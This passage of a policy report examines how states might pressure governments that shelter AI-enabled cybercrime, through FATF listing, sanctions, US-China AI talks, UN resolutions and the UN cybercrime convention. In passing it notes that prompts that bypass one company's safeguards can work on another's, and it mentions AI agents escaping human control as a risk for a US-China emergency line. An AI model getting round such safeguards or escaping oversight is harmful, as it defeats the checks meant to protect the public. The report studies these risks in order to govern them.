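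In the article she used a survival model, a statistical method for estimating how long something takes to happen, to study how quickly countries adopted laws that criminalized terrorist financing as the FATF requires. Listed countries adopted such laws faster than unlisted ones, and the list had more effect on countries that depended more on international finance. She also studied cross-border lending and interviewed officials and bankers.

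However, the FATF doesn't choose countries at random, and American diplomats and the IMF usually press a listed government as well. For example, the loan program Pakistan began with the IMF in 2019 included commitments on its FATF action plan. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of the banks' pressure statistically. Research on payments does support part of her account. In 2016 Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer international payments, although the number they sent did not change.

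Other researchers disagree about how the FATF works or how much good it does. Mark Nance argued in 2018 that it relies less on coercion than its reputation suggests, and more on peer review and learning among officials. Jason Sharman found that poorer countries often adopted anti-money-laundering laws to look respectable and got little for the expense. In 2014 Terence Halliday, Michael Levi and Peter Reuter examined the FATF's evaluations and found little evidence in them that the system reduced crime.

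Morse's result and these criticisms can all be correct, because she mainly explains why governments pass laws, which limits how far her finding applies to tolerance. Russia already has laws against hacking, and its police choose when to enforce them. Cambodia's case is more discouraging, because it left the grey list while scam compounds were flourishing. It had been listed from February 2019 until February 2023, and came off after doing enough to complete a plan that did not address the compounds.

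The FATF is also lenient with powerful countries. In 2016 it rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, but it has never put the country on either list. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Sharman tested compliance with such rules by emailing thousands of firms around the world and asking for anonymous shell companies. Firms in reputed tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, and Ukraine tried and failed to get Russia put on the black list in the following months. Byman's objection about allies also applies to the FATF, and its consensus rule protects some rivals too.

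### Who pays, on what proof, and for how long

| Tool | Who pays | Proof needed | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury sanctions | The listed person or company and their business partners | Officials' reason to believe, sometimes based on secret evidence | The listed party petitions for removal |
| Visa restrictions | The individual and close family | Suspicion, without a charge or conviction | The State Department changes its mind |
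| Terrorism list | The government and, through it, much of the population | A finding of repeated support | Six months without support or a change of leadership, but often a political deal |
| Ransomware designation (never enacted) | The same groups, if the president chose to impose penalties | A finding of support, including safe haven | Untested |
| FATF grey list | Banks first, then importers, borrowers and families who receive remittances | Peer review against published standards | The country finishes a published plan |

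The measures that require the least proof also affect a host state the least. Bitdefender notes that the new visa policy doesn't require a criminal charge. Acting on so little proof is tolerable when the penalty is a canceled trip, but it would be a poor basis for cutting a country off from trade.

Sanctions on individuals can reach the people who profit from tolerance, including officials, such as a senator who owns the buildings where the operations are run. They can also prompt other governments to act. The U.S. Treasury Department credits its first sanctions on the Prince Group, in October 2025, with setting off arrests around the world and seizures and freezes of assets worth billions. The department is judging its own work, and prosecutors charged the group's chairman at the same time, so the sanctions may not deserve all the credit. The result is still impressive for a measure that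 named no government.

The weak point of these sanctions is how they are lifted. The Treasury maintains that they are meant to change behavior rather than to punish, but they target the listed person's behavior, so Cambodia would gain nothing under Kok An's listing by investigating him. A government on the grey list knows what it has to do to end the penalty and how much remains to be done. None of the American tools makes this as clear.

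### What a list for AI misuse would have to measure

Counting attacks or losses by country of origin would be a poor way to decide which states to list. Estimates of losses vary widely. The Senate's bill for 2027 cites $7.6 billion that foreign cybercriminals stole from Americans in 2025, counting only cases reported to the FBI, and $119 billion a year that Americans lose to all online scams. Origins are even less certain than losses, and a count of attacking machines would put the United States near the top because it has so many servers.

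Proving that a criminal used AI at all is also very hard, as the investigation of the British school attack showed. A list limited to AI misuse would therefore leave out most of the relevant crimes for lack of proof. It would be more practical to rate how governments respond to hacking, extortion and fraud against foreigners, whatever tools are used, and to add a few questions about AI, such as whether police can get records from AI companies in their country and whether they pass evidence of abuse to foreign victims.

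The most useful measure would compare how police treat local and foreign victims. Suppose police in one country investigate 60 percent of well-documented complaints from local victims and 5 percent of equally good complaints from abroad. In a second country, they investigate 8 percent of local complaints and 5 percent of foreign ones. Foreigners get equally little help in both countries, but the first government is choosing not to act, so it belongs on a list. The second probably can't act and needs training and money.

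Target states would supply the complaints, so they could manipulate the result. A government could send hundreds of requests about its critics abroad and then complain that nobody answered. The list's keeper should count only requests that concern conduct that is a crime in both countries and include evidence such as names, addresses or payment records. It would also need a minimum number of cases, since 5 percent of 20 requests is one investigation. The host should be able to publish a response to each refusal counted against it.

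If the United States kept the list, it could act quickly, but it would face the same temptations as with its terrorism list, and few people would expect it to rate itself fairly. At the UN, Russia has already used its veto to end the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. A new group of willing countries could be stricter with outsiders than with its own members.

The easiest option may be to use the FATF. It already expects countries to pursue the proceeds of fraud and extortion, and in 2023 it published studies of the financial flows from ransomware and online fraud. Its evaluators could make the comparison between local and foreign victims during their visits, and banks already read its lists. But it could cover only crimes that make money, which leaves out most espionage and many sexual deepfakes. China is also a member and could look for allies to block its own listing.

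Banks may also be the wrong enforcers for some of these crimes. Companies that rent out computing power or AI models could check customers from listed countries more carefully, much as banks do. These checks would delay honest programmers in those countries, but North Korea's workers would avoid them by posing as citizens of an unlisted country. The checks would not cover downloaded models.

A list enforced by banks would put the most pressure on small, poor countries that rely on a few foreign banks, including some countries that scam gangs are now moving to. Their governments may have only a handful of officers who can investigate online fraud. In 2024, the FATF decided to give the least developed countries two years instead of one to improve before it considers listing them, and a list for AI misuse would need to give them at least as much time.

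## Agreements between states on AI misuse

An agreement lets a target state hold the host to its own promise, whereas sanctions often punish a government for breaking a rule it never accepted. For AI, the most useful promises would come from the United States and China. Chan notes in *AI risks from non-state actors* that their laboratories develop and operate the vast majority of the world's top models. The essay and three replies to it come from an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019.

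### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Earlier official talks between the United States and China achieved little. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors, writes that it had no substantive outcome. That November, their presidents agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zheng calls this agreement largely symbolic.

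The current talks stem from a May 2026 summit in Beijing, where the United States and China agreed to a new round on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials also saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. In September the two sides discussed AI during their eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI, presumably within the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported plans for an emergency line on major risks, such as AI agents that escape human control.

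Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, though American officials had announced the incident line beforehand. Both governments then said in short statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", and China's State Council said "in November 2026". The White House also called the subject "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

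Neither statement defined an incident. According to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, Chinese negotiators hoped to agree in November on common grades of risk and on rules for which incidents to report, how quickly, and what would follow if a government failed to report one. They also wanted more countries to take part. The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that in October the two sides were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the next summit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to cover shared testing methods as well as the alert channel.

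As of November 17, the channel still had no published threshold or staff, and nobody had said what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

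It is unclear whether the separate November exchange took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no separate session of the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement, which may be a loose account of the same pledge. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as set for November. The only concrete result Bessent reported concerns military decisions, so it doesn't oblige either government to arrest hackers.

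### Letting companies police themselves

American officials have reportedly also considered a lighter arrangement, in which AI companies in both countries police themselves and share information. If OpenAI closed the account of someone preparing an attack, for example, it could describe the person's methods to a Chinese developer, which would search its own accounts for the same pattern. This could work quickly, since the companies already hold the records and wouldn't have to wait for diplomats.

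But these companies are competitors, and the American ones are in a dispute with several Chinese developers over distillation. A prompt that got past one company's safeguards can also help someone get past another's. Chinese rules require AI services to report lawbreaking users to the authorities, so a tip from an American company could reach a ministry accused of buying stolen data. Companies also cannot arrest anyone, and a criminal whose account has been closed can download an open-weight model. Voluntary sharing would probably catch careless newcomers but do little about a group with official protection.

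### The Brookings-Tsinghua proposals

Chan proposes three forms of cooperation between the governments. They could agree on safety guidelines for models, including limits on help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. Without such an agreement, criminals would choose whichever country's models had the weakest safeguards, which he calls "safety arbitrage". The governments could also share information about people who try to misuse models, such as their prompts, patterns of behavior and likely aims. Finally, they could set up a hotline so that if a group attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other, officials could clarify its source before anyone retaliated.

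The hotline is the only one of these that the two governments have adopted, at least on paper. Exchanging information would help more against ordinary crime but is harder to arrange, because each side would reveal how it detects attackers. According to EconoTimes, Chan has since suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information and warned that distrust could hinder even that.

Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor, broadly agrees with Chan but sets conditions. Qi wants the two countries to begin with small steps on specific dangers, such as attacks on hospitals and banks, and to avoid restrictions that would hold back poorer countries' development. Qi also asks them to help countries that lack the means to police AI-enabled crime. Such help would be useful in the places scam gangs are now moving to.

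Zheng considers cooperation between the two countries necessary but "far from sufficient", because powerful models spread quickly and cheaply and criminals can use the least regulated system anywhere, including in a third country. Zheng therefore wants the two governments to agree on red lines, promote them in regional and global forums, and use the UN's new scientific panel and dialogue on AI to specify what each state must do to prevent misuse. This proposal is close to Beijing's official position. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI.

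Zheng is right about third countries, but a wider agreement takes longer to reach and usually ends up weaker. An agreement between two states would also cover a large share of the models that criminals use today. The more serious problem is that all the essays treat hackers and terrorists as a common enemy. Qi notes that companies and researchers blur the line between state and private activity, but none of the essays discusses a private group that one of the two governments wants to keep active.

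### When the host finds the group useful

Suppose American investigators find a Chinese contractor using AI agents to break into hospitals, and the contractor also sells stolen email to a provincial police bureau. American officials send the names and server addresses to Beijing through the incident channel. If Chinese officials pass them to the police, the police may warn the contractor. Chinese officials could also reply that the channel is for models that malfunction, and that this model did what its user asked. Nothing the two governments have published would make that reply a violation.

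The notice could still have some value as evidence under UN norm 13(c) that the host knew. But governments usually keep hotline messages confidential, so the warning wouldn't embarrass the host. The channel would be more useful against tolerated groups if the host had to reply within, say, 30 days and the sender could announce a failure to reply. The United States may not want that rule either, since China could use it to demand answers about American hacking.

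Michael O'Hanlon, the other American contributor, suspects that measures like Chan's will work only if the major powers act with a shared purpose and stop using these technologies against each other. That seems too pessimistic about crime, because China and the United States cooperate against groups that harm both of them. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that joint work against online fraud has had positive results. Chinese victims lose money to scam compounds too, and Beijing took custody of the biggest operator. A channel for AI misuse should work best against that kind of group and worst against contractors that break into foreign ministries for Chinese customers.

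### Resolution 1373 and the ban on safe haven

The UN Security Council can bind every member state, including those that would never have signed a treaty. It did so on September 28, 2001, with Resolution 1373, which requires every state to deny safe haven to people who finance, plan, support or commit terrorist acts, and to stop them from using its territory against other countries. States must also freeze terrorists' money and help with each other's investigations, and they may not refuse extradition on the grounds that a crime was politically motivated. The resolution bans "active or passive" support for terrorists, so it covers much of what Byman later called passive sponsorship.

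Governments report to the Counter-Terrorism Committee, which is made up of the Security Council's members. By 2003 every UN member had sent in a first report, an unusually high response for a UN reporting duty. But the committee can't punish anyone. If a state does nothing, the committee can ask more questions, offer training, and send experts if the state lets them in. Only the Council can impose a penalty, and any of its five permanent members can veto it.

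Resolution 1373 bound Pakistan from 2001, but Pakistani courts convicted Hafiz Saeed only in 2020, under pressure from the Financial Action Task Force's grey list. The resolution gave other governments a legal basis for their demands, but little in it gave Pakistan a reason to meet them.

Most AI misuse falls outside Resolution 1373 because extortion and fraud aren't terrorism. Governments could ask the Council for a similar resolution on AI, but the main complaint about Resolution 1373 is that it never defined terrorism. Human rights groups have long objected that this let governments use their new powers against peaceful opponents. "AI misuse" is even vaguer. An authoritarian government might apply it to a satirical deepfake of its president and demand that other states hand over the artist. A new resolution would therefore have to list particular acts, such as disabling a hospital's computers.

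### How Resolution 1540 works

Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, is a closer model because it is meant to keep dangerous technology away from private groups. It followed the discovery that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, had sold equipment for enriching uranium to Libya, Iran and North Korea.

Under the resolution, states may not help private groups get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that ban such groups from making, acquiring or using these weapons, and ban anyone from assisting or financing attempts to do so. They must also guard and account for the materials, police their borders and control exports. The ban applies regardless of the tools used, so it already covers someone who uses AI to design a biological weapon.

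Each government had to send its first report within six months. A committee's experts use these reports and other official sources to fill in a matrix, a long table that lists each duty beside the country's laws and its means of enforcing them. The government can correct or add to the entries. A government that lacks something, such as port scanners, can ask for help, and the committee looks for a donor. The committee doesn't grade compliance, and its experts visit only when a state invites them.

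Two years after the resolution, 129 states had reported. By the time of a 2022 review, about 185 of 193 had done so, although some governments had filed once and seldom updated their reports. The Council has extended the committee's mandate until 2032. A completed matrix shows that a law exists, but it is little evidence that anyone enforces it.

Some of those laws filled real gaps. A factory in Malaysia had made centrifuge parts for Khan's network, and Malaysian police concluded that the company hadn't known what the parts were for. Malaysia had no comprehensive law controlling such exports until it passed one in 2010, partly under American pressure. Reporting is well suited to cases like this, where a government has no particular wish to protect the trade but hasn't legislated against it.

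Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned Khan in February 2004, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him. Pakistan was on the Security Council that April and voted for Resolution 1540, which did not require it to reopen the case. A government can thus accept a duty to control private proliferators while protecting a notorious one. If a state does nothing to carry out the resolution, its row in the matrix that records implementation stays empty and its neighbors may complain, but the Council has never imposed sanctions on a state merely for that failure.

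### Why AI is harder to fence

Zheng credits the nuclear system's success against private groups to strict controls on materials, duties on each state to regulate its companies and citizens, and agreement among the major powers that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. He doubts that governments can copy this system for AI, because AI costs little, has many legitimate uses, and businesses everywhere already have it. O'Hanlon writes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that arms inspectors look for.

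AI models are physically very different from nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough to make a bomb. If someone stole that much, an inspector could measure the shortfall. An AI model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief can copy the model without removing anything, and can then make more copies from that one.

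Governments can control chips more easily than model files. AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, but a gang can run an existing model on a few rented machines. Export controls may therefore slow a country's AI laboratories without stopping its criminals from using existing models.

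An agreement on AI modeled on Resolution 1540 would have to focus on what governments can still control. It could require states to outlaw AI-enabled attacks on foreigners, make companies that host models keep records for investigators, and name an office that answers foreign requests at any hour. It could also require developers to protect the weights of unreleased models. These duties would help in countries whose laws have gaps, but they would change little in Russia, where the problem isn't a lack of laws.

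All five permanent members of the Council would also have to let such a resolution pass. They agreed in 2001 and 2004 because each feared terrorists with few ties to any of the five. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19 but reached no new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Even if they had agreed on a binding rule, China and Russia might not have followed it. Both let the Council require them to send North Korean workers home, and many of those workers have not left.

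### The UN cybercrime convention

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but it can cover police work in more detail. Russia campaigned for years for a UN treaty on cybercrime as an alternative to the Budapest Convention of 2001, which it never joined. In 2019 the United States and the EU opposed opening negotiations, but they later took part. The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and some 70 governments signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, including Russia, China and Britain but not the United States.

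The convention requires its members to criminalize certain acts, including breaking into computers, damaging data and committing fraud online, whether a person or an AI agent typed the commands. It fits deepfakes less well, because it covers sharing intimate images without consent but defines them as recordings that were private at the time, and a fabricated scene was never recorded.

The duties on evidence are probably the most useful for AI cases. Each member must name a contact who is available around the clock, and must be able to order companies to preserve data. If a gang in one country used a chatbot hosted in another, police in the first country could ask the second to have the company preserve the account's records while they prepared a full request.

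The convention accepts that many countries won't extradite their own citizens. A state that refuses for that reason must submit the case to its own prosecutors if the other state asks, and they must handle it like any other serious offense under domestic law. If Russia ratified the convention and followed this rule, it could no longer ignore a well-documented case against a hacker just because his victims were American.

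The host state could still refuse on several grounds. It need not extradite someone for an act that isn't a crime in both countries, or if it has good reason to think the request is meant to punish the person for their politics, religion or origin. It can withhold evidence if helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or "other essential interests". It has to give reasons for refusing, but an intelligence service that uses a hacker can always cite security. A member that does nothing may face criticism at the conference where members review the treaty. Another member can take the dispute to arbitration and eventually to the International Court of Justice, unless the host opted out of that clause when it joined.

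Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other groups worry instead that governments will help each other too much. Members of the convention can request electronic evidence about any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, which in some countries includes criticizing the ruler or having gay sex. The groups also object that the safeguards depend heavily on each country's own law, and that the convention does too little to protect security researchers, who break into systems to find flaws. The convention's defenders point to a clause that forbids using it to suppress human rights. Iran tried to delete that clause during the negotiations but lost the vote 102 to 23.

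The critics are right that the clause offers limited protection when both governments want the same dissident, because the convention allows a state to refuse an abusive request but mostly doesn't require it to. Removing the grounds for refusal would be worse, however, because Canada needs them to protect exiles, even though Russia would use them to protect hackers.

None of the cybercrime convention's duties applies until 40 states have ratified it, and hardly any did in the first months after the signing. The UN convention on organized crime, which also needed 40 ratifications, took almost three years from signature to entry into force. At that pace, the cybercrime convention would enter into force in the second half of 2028.

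### The Counter Ransomware Initiative

The United States brought together about 30 governments in 2021 to form the Counter Ransomware Initiative, which had nearly 70 members by 2024. The initiative has no treaty. Its members share warnings about attacks and information about the cryptocurrency wallets that gangs use, and they help each other investigate. In 2022 they said they intended to hold ransomware criminals accountable and "not provide them safe haven". In 2023 most of them agreed that their national governments shouldn't pay ransoms.

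This arrangement commits a host state to more than the US-China channel does, because it covers criminals as well as models. A member that ignores the promise faces no formal penalty, though other members may share less with it. The arrangement suits governments that already want to help but struggle to find the right contact. Police could use the shared wallet data whether or not a gang had used AI.

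Russia and China don't belong to the initiative, so its promise on safe haven doesn't bind Russia, which shelters the most important gangs. Inviting Russia to join would do little to solve this. Members would have to decide whether to share their evidence with Russian officials, knowing that the FSB has recruited hackers from among its own suspects. Even without Russia, the initiative can still make ransomware less profitable by putting pressure on the servers, cryptocurrency exchanges and helpers in its members' own territory.
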